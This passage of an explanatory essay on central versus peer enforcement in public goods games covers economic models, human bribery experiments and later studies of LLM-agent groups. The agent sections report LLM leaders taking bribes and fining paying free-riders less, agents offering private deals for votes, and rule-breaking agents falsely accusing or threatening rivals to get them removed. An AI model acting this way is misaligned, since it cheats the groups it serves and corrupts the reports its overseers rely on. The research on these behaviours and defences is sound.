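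*x* = *g*(*y*) and *y* = *kf*(*x*) × δ/(1 − δ)

The first condition means a producer will contribute as much as the penalty would take from her. The second means the enforcer will spend as much on punishing as all future contributions are worth to him.

Suppose that in a group of five, a contribution of *x* gives every other member 10√*x* coins, and people value the next round a tenth as much as the present one. The group can rely on the threat that everyone will stop contributing if anyone shirks, or it can appoint one member as the enforcer and have the other four produce. The table shows the most that each producer can be expected to contribute, calculated from the model's formulas. In the last column, the other producers also withhold their contributions for one round after an offence.

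| What each coin of punishment takes from the offender | No enforcer | Enforcer punishes alone | Enforcer and producers both punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 coins | 16 | 178 | 54 |
| 0.8 coins | 16 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 coins | 16 | 4.9 | 13.9 |

In the first row, deterrence is weaker when the producers join the enforcer in punishing an offender. The enforcer acting alone is willing to spend 59 coins on punishment, and the offender loses three times as much. If the producers also withhold their contributions for a round, the enforcer expects to gain less in the future and will spend only 11 coins. The offender then loses 32 coins from the enforcer's punishment and 22 from the producers', a total of 54 instead of 178.

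In the second row, the enforcer's punishment is weak, so the group loses less by weakening his motive and gains more from the producers' own punishment, and combining the two is best. In the third row, the enforcer achieves so little that the group would do better to make him a producer again. If the group does have an enforcer, the combination becomes the better choice once each coin he spends on punishment takes less than one coin from the offender.

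Punishing an offender repeatedly for one offence would not help either. He would have less reason to return to full cooperation while the punishment lasted, and the enforcer would lose the benefit of his work.

Real police officers earn salaries and have superiors. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the argument still applies if enforcers are paid from taxes on what people produce, because a collapse in cooperation would then cut their income. They also describe a hierarchy in which higher-ranking enforcers punish lower-ranking ones who neglect their duty. The public then has to withdraw cooperation only if every rank neglects its duty.

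In Jackson and Xing's model, shunning convicts helps because no officer's motive depends on how the neighbours behave. This may conflict less than it seems to with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, in which producers can't exclude one person and have to withhold their contributions from everybody. A city that avoids one convicted trader carries on with nearly all its other business, so its police would lose very little.

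### An enforcer at every meeting

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of a large society, people meet in small random groups, and every group has at least one enforcer who sees exactly what each producer contributes, an advantage that a canal guard lacks. The model therefore tests the value of force but assumes away much of the problem of detecting violations.

In one version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, producers know only what their current partners did in the previous round, while enforcers know everything that anyone has ever done. The one-time penalty is then the best arrangement that doesn't single out particular people. Giving enforcers more information than producers reverses the claim that neighbours see more than an authority. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that enforcers might learn this much from the producers, or by sharing information within an organisation such as a police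 force. If producers are the source, the result depends on their willingness to report.

Even if people see only what happens in their own groups, the one-time penalty supports more cooperation than a general withdrawal when enforcers are effective enough or people care enough about the future. If people know what their partners last did, the one-time penalty is also the best of the arrangements in which a single mistake doesn't disrupt cooperation in later rounds.

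When producers know more than enforcers, the one-time penalty may not be best. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct an example with four producers and two enforcers in which someone can shirk three times in front of the same neighbour but different enforcers. The neighbour then stops cooperating for good. The latest enforcer doesn't know this and still expects cooperation to resume, so he punishes the offender, who suffers both penalties. But this raises the highest possible contribution only from 493.827 to 493.830.

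### Authorities for sale

An enforcer might also use his power to rob the producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the producers' threat to stop cooperating deters this too, as long as people can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish, though bribes are harder to see.

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds bribery to a model of pool punishment by Sigmund and colleagues. In the original model, people who pay for a central punisher take over the population, because the punisher fines everyone who doesn't pay, including those who punish free-riders on their own. The new model adds a *corruptor*, who contributes nothing to the public good and bribes the authority to leave him alone, though individuals can still punish him. In the simulations, the bribe was half of what honest supporters paid for the punishment pool.

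The table shows how common each strategy is in the long run in a population of 100. People tend to copy strategies that earn more.

| Strategy | Weak central fines | Heavy central fines | Heavy fines, both kinds of punishment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute and punish free-riders in person | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Contribute and pay for the authority | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Contribute and leave punishment to others | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
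| Contribute, pay for the authority and punish in person | – | – | 96% |
| Bribe the authority | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Free-ride | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Stay out of the game | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |

About 95 percent of people contribute to the public good when fines are weak, but only about half do when fines are heavy. Heavy fines drive out most of the people who punish in person, who had kept corruptors in check, and the remaining taxpayers fund an authority that corruptors can bribe.

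In the last column, people can pay for the authority and also punish offenders themselves without being fined for it. Nearly everyone does both, although this is the most expensive way to cooperate, and cooperation stays high no matter how heavy the fines are. Abdallah and colleagues compare this strategy to paying taxes while also serving on juries, suing wrongdoers or voting against a government.

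The authority in Abdallah and colleagues' model accepts every bribe, whereas Vilela Mendes and Aguirre's authorities ruin a society by growing too numerous. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why anyone would create a strong authority, since people who punish in person do nearly as well without one. One obvious reason is to avoid revenge, but nobody in the model retaliates against individuals who punish.

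Experiments confirm that bribery can make an authority's strength a problem. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes a study that he and three colleagues ran with 274 people in Canada. Groups of four to seven played a public goods game with 10 points each, and in every round the computer randomly picked one member as leader. Leaders punished with money from a fixed tax, so punishing cost them nothing extra. In some versions, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could accept each player's offer, punish the player or do nothing.

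Leaders had good reason to prefer bribes to contributions. A leader kept the whole of a bribed point, while each point in the pot returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to every member, depending on the group. When bribery was possible, contributions fell by 25 percent on average. Each tax point a leader spent took three points from the target if the leader was strong and one if the leader was weak. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones.

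In some rounds, Muthukrishna and his colleagues showed the players what the leader contributed, what each player had offered and how the leader had responded. The table shows how bribery and this full transparency changed contributions, in standard deviations.

| Payment per point in the pot | Leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Weak | −0.21 | −0.01 |
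| 0.3 | Strong | −0.53 | +0.47 |
| 0.6 | Weak | −0.39 | +0.24 |
| 0.6 | Strong | −0.57 | +0.32 |

Bribery did more damage under strong leaders at both rates of payment, but transparency also helped most there. The players could not punish one another, so the experiment doesn't test the mixed strategy that keeps cooperation high in Abdallah and colleagues' model. Unlike Fehr and Williams's voters, they also could not replace a corrupt leader, because the computer chose a new one every round.

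Transparency failed where the pot paid little and the leader was weak, and players who saw only the leader's contribution gave even less. Muthukrishna argues that learning what others do improves people's behavior only if they already share a norm against corruption. Otherwise they learn that everybody takes bribes and how much to offer.

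## Do groups of AI agents face the same trade-off?

Researchers now use AI agents instead of people in public goods games, including a version of the bribery game that Muthukrishna and his colleagues used. Each agent is a program that sends a description of the situation to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and carries out the action the model returns.

Groups of AI agents might not face the same trade-off as human groups. Whoever runs a group of agents can record every message and action, so a central authority could see at least as much as the members do. The authority's safety from revenge is an advantage only if agents would retaliate when punished.

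Earlier work used simpler agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let such agents punish either their own partners or agents that had wronged others. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation, but populations whose agents punished their own partners earned more overall. Language models differ because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty about grudges and revenge.

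### Agents that did not strike back

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had AI agents play the game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had run with students. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each member received 20 tokens per round. Each token put into the shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version the agents could also punish one another, paying 1 token for every 3 they took away. All the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which Teo tested in six sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

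The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered those of Teo's agents at every size. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Retaliation |
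|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | 0.04 |

At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model leaned towards punishing low contributors. People may use such antisocial punishment as revenge, but two of the models did it most strongly in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Teo warns that the choice of targets changed a good deal with the wording of the game.

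If agents never retaliate, one of the main reasons for central enforcement disappears, because any agent with the resources to punish could do so as safely as an authority could. The other reasons would remain, since someone would still have to provide those resources.

Teo's experiment gives this conclusion little support, because the agents had almost no chance to retaliate. The prompt for the punishment decision listed only the four players' contributions in the current round, with no record of earlier punishment, and stated that targets would not learn who had punished them. An agent that doesn't know it was punished can't retaliate, so this design would produce a correlation near zero even with a vengeful model.

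The prompts may also explain why punishment did not raise contributions. None of the contribution prompts Teo printed mentions that other players can punish. The students knew this before they chose, but an agent would have had to work it out from its earnings, if those included the penalties at all. Teo also compared the agents with people, whose contributions fall by about 0.91 tokens a round when nobody can punish. Much of the gain from punishment among people therefore comes from preventing this decline, and contributions never declined for most of Teo's agents.

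*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, a preliminary study from 2025, offers evidence for the same conclusion. Its agents started with strategies described in words and could change them. Defectors took over when the agents received no explicit values for the punishment, but the whole group adopted cooperative strategies when the stated penalties were large.

Language models also seem able to retaliate, or at least to take retaliation into account. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that declined to punish because this "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers made one player stop cooperating. The other agent retaliated in the same round and cooperated again as soon as its rival did. But it was responding to a betrayal, not to a deserved punishment, and it is retaliation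 for deserved punishment that discourages neighbours from speaking up. Testing for that would require agents that remember who punished them and can retaliate.

Memory matters for deterrence too, since the condition *pf* > *g* assumes the violator can anticipate the penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for managing a knowledge base that agents write together, adapts Ostrom's graduated sanctions to account for this. Warnings, posting limits, suspensions and bans can deter an agent that remembers them, or persuade its operator to fix it. For an agent without memory, they only limit the damage by reducing how often it can post.

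### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether AI agents would choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a pot that was multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

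They compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first row shows results from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
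| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models, and three of them nearly always chose the group with sanctions. But they seldom punished anyone, and the rewards they gave were a weak substitute. If all seven agents are in one group, a free-rider saves 20 tokens and loses only 4.6 from the pot, a gain of 15.4. The others can cancel this gain with 6 punishment tokens. To cancel it with rewards, each contributor would have to receive about 16 tokens more than the free-rider. The ordinary models seem to have been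 inclined to contribute anyway, and the sanctions seem to have had little effect on their cooperation.

This would make their cooperation fragile if a determined free-rider joined. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment didn't test that.

Groups of o1-mini drifted towards contributing nothing. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions reasoned that giving 0 tokens "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and his colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself produce cooperation. The stronger claim that reasoning destroys cooperation fits the table less well, because o3-mini contributed more at each higher level of effort. However, the results for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run. The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in other ways, and all of them date from early 2025 or before.

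### Rules that agents write for themselves

Human communities often write penalties into their own rules, as the Japanese villages did. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) examined whether AI agents would do the same. They put six agents running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B into three settings: a small map where teams gathered resources, a public goods game and a trading market. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the worst-performing agent.

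Some groups had no rules. In others, the agents could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. A third set received rules from an *evolutionary search*, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a list of rules and a program kept the versions that scored best in trial games. Scores rose with wealth and survival and fell with conflict, which in the public goods game meant tokens spent on punishment.

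In the public goods game, groups without rules scored 0.336, groups that voted on their own rules scored 0.376, and groups with evolved rules scored 0.472. The highest possible score was about 0.6. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round, to announce that they would, and to spend one token punishing anyone who had given less.

None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, ten in each setting, proposed that members punish each other at their own cost. They preferred penalties that somebody else would impose, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who contributed too little. Niranjani and colleagues write that roughly half the groups adopted such administrative penalties, but their keyword count gives 29 of 30. The agents in effect wrote rules for a central authority that didn't exist, since no program carried out the deductions. Each agent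 read the rule and decided whether to comply.

Niranjani and his colleagues don't show that peer punishment explains much of the evolved rules' success, though they say it does and call it the mechanism that sustains cooperation. The conflict score was zero in every public goods run, so no agent spent a token on punishment, even under the rule that called for it. The threat of punishment may have worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, as can happen among people, or the agents may just have followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Testing the rules without the punishment clause would separate the two explanations.

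Agents with evolved rules also kept contributing after the researchers lowered the pot's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, even though every token contributed then destroyed value. They scored 0.477, below both the groups without rules (0.513) and the groups that wrote their own (0.536). Agents who set their own rules knew the multiplier they were playing under. Ostrom made a similar argument for letting herders, rather than a distant agency, decide how many animals a meadow can feed.

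Agents may be reluctant to adopt harsh penalties even when a program would enforce them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five agents who share a fishery and write their rules as short computer programs, which the game runs. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much or remove it from the group. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the fishery, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down. This reluctance was not fixed, since the agents did sacrifice peers and themselves, and the researchers could influence how readily they did so.

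### Managers who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent, the manager, the power to punish. Groups of five played 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The manager saw what everybody had contributed, while the workers saw only the total. Each round the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token spent took 3 from the recipient or gave them 3. Depending on the version, the manager kept the role throughout, the role rotated every round, or the manager faced an election every five rounds.

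They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. They measured cooperation as the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, so contributing 1 token counted as much as contributing 20. Without a manager, Grok agents cooperated 16 percent of the time and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents cooperated 100 percent of the time and Qwen agents between 56 and 76 percent.

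The groups with a manager could also send messages, though, and the groups without one in this comparison could not. In another part of the study, Grok cooperated 95 percent of the time with messages alone, and Qwen 62 percent. So adding a manager raised cooperation by at most 5 percentage points for Grok, and changed it by anywhere from −6 to +14 points for Qwen. Even these figures are shaky, because Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition with neither manager nor messages twice, and Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one run and 56 percent in the other.

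Mixed groups give a fairer test, because agents in them could send messages whether or not they had a manager. Seyedin and her colleagues made six mixed groups by leaving out one model at a time. With an elected manager, all six cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, the group with no Qwen agent stayed at 99.5 percent, while the other five fell to between 80.5 and 90 percent. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two were contributing almost nothing by the last round. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing without a manager. Peer influence was enough to keep one potential free-rider contributing, and a manager helped when there were two, although each figure rests on only two trials.

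Elections did little to discipline the managers. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Agents who voted against the manager split their votes among several challengers. When the post came with a salary, agents running on five of the six models offered private deals for votes, while without a salary only those running on Claude and Qwen had done so. By contrast, the students in Fehr and Williams's experiment could replace their punisher every round and mostly chose ones who punished sensibly.

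A manager with the power to punish may also be open to bribes. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) adapted Muthukrishna's game for groups of five agents with one permanent leader and ran 4,320 games. Leaders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free-riders who offered them payment, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Leaders running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did not favour those who paid, but some fined so heavily that the fines used up much of the gain from cooperation.

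Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines did not reliably reduce the harm from bribery. In the Luna groups, allowing payments to the leader cut total earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent when the records were private, and by 8.4 to 20.2 percent when they were public. Muthukrishna's human groups, by contrast, mostly gained from full transparency when bribery was possible. The agents could see that a leader was taking payments but could not remove the leader.

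Central force therefore fails among agents in some of the ways it does among people. But both experiments assume away the other half of the trade-off, the difficulty of detecting violations. The manager or leader sees exactly what each member contributed, as the enforcers do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

### Peers report and a platform removes

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates something closer to the way a village and a police force divide the work. Agents could report one another to the platform that hosted them, and the platform could permanently remove an agent, which then earned nothing. The agents wrote marketing posts, answered users' requests as competing chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had its own rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims.

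Half the agents in each group tended to follow the rules and half tended to break them. In one version, the rule-breakers had been trained on unrelated bad material, such as poor medical advice. In others, they were prompted to win aggressively or to abuse the reporting system.

At first, the platform removed anyone who was reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, it removed rule-following agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers, because many rule-breakers falsely accused their competitors. In the fishery, rule-breakers who had learned their habits from bad training material mostly told the truth, because other agents' overfishing hurt them too, just as wage theft hurt the road workers in Olken's study.

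Ye and Steinhardt then changed what the platform did with a report. They tried having a small language model check it first, and removing the reporter if the check failed. They also gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how much a false report counts. The platform adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported an agent and checks that agent once the sum reaches two-thirds.

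A new agent starts with a reliability of two-thirds, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, one false report halves its reliability to one-third, and the platform then won't check its reports unless someone else backs them up. The agent needs six accurate reports to return to two-thirds. A second false report cuts its reliability to one-sixth, and recovery then takes 18 accurate reports.

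The table shows how well each method separated rule-breaking agents from the rest when bad training material had caused the rule-breaking. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| How the platform treats reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
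| Weighs reports by reliability, all errors equal | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Weighs reports by reliability, repeated errors count more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking helped in all 12 combinations of setting and rule-breaker that Ye and Steinhardt tried. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents whose prompts encouraged false reports. But it also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes, and in the chatbot setting it did worse than chance. The method in the last row came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It is a form of graduated sanction, applied to the reporting agents instead of the agents they accuse.

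The platform has more power over agents than any state has over people, since it can switch an agent off and the agent can't retaliate. Agents that report violations are less safe than the platform. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few rule-breaking agents threaten competitors, so agents can intimidate each other, though this was rare in their study. Removing an agent also doesn't keep its operator out, because the operator can start a new agent under another name, so *Deliberative Curation* limits newcomers' influence.

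*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) separates monitoring from punishment differently, giving each agent that harvests a shared resource one tendency to monitor others and another to punish them. A researcher could use this design to make detection scarce without changing the power to punish, as DeAngelo and Gee did with students.

Ye and Steinhardt relied on peer reports in every version, so they can't say whether a platform would catch more violations by reading every agent's records itself. They thought such monitoring would be hard to scale, and they used a very small model even for their checker because a large one would have cost too much. An operator of a few dozen agents could probably afford to read everything, and would then see more than any agent does. An operator of a platform with millions of agents with different owners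 would be more like the tax agency that audits one return in 280, and would depend on reports for what it didn't read.
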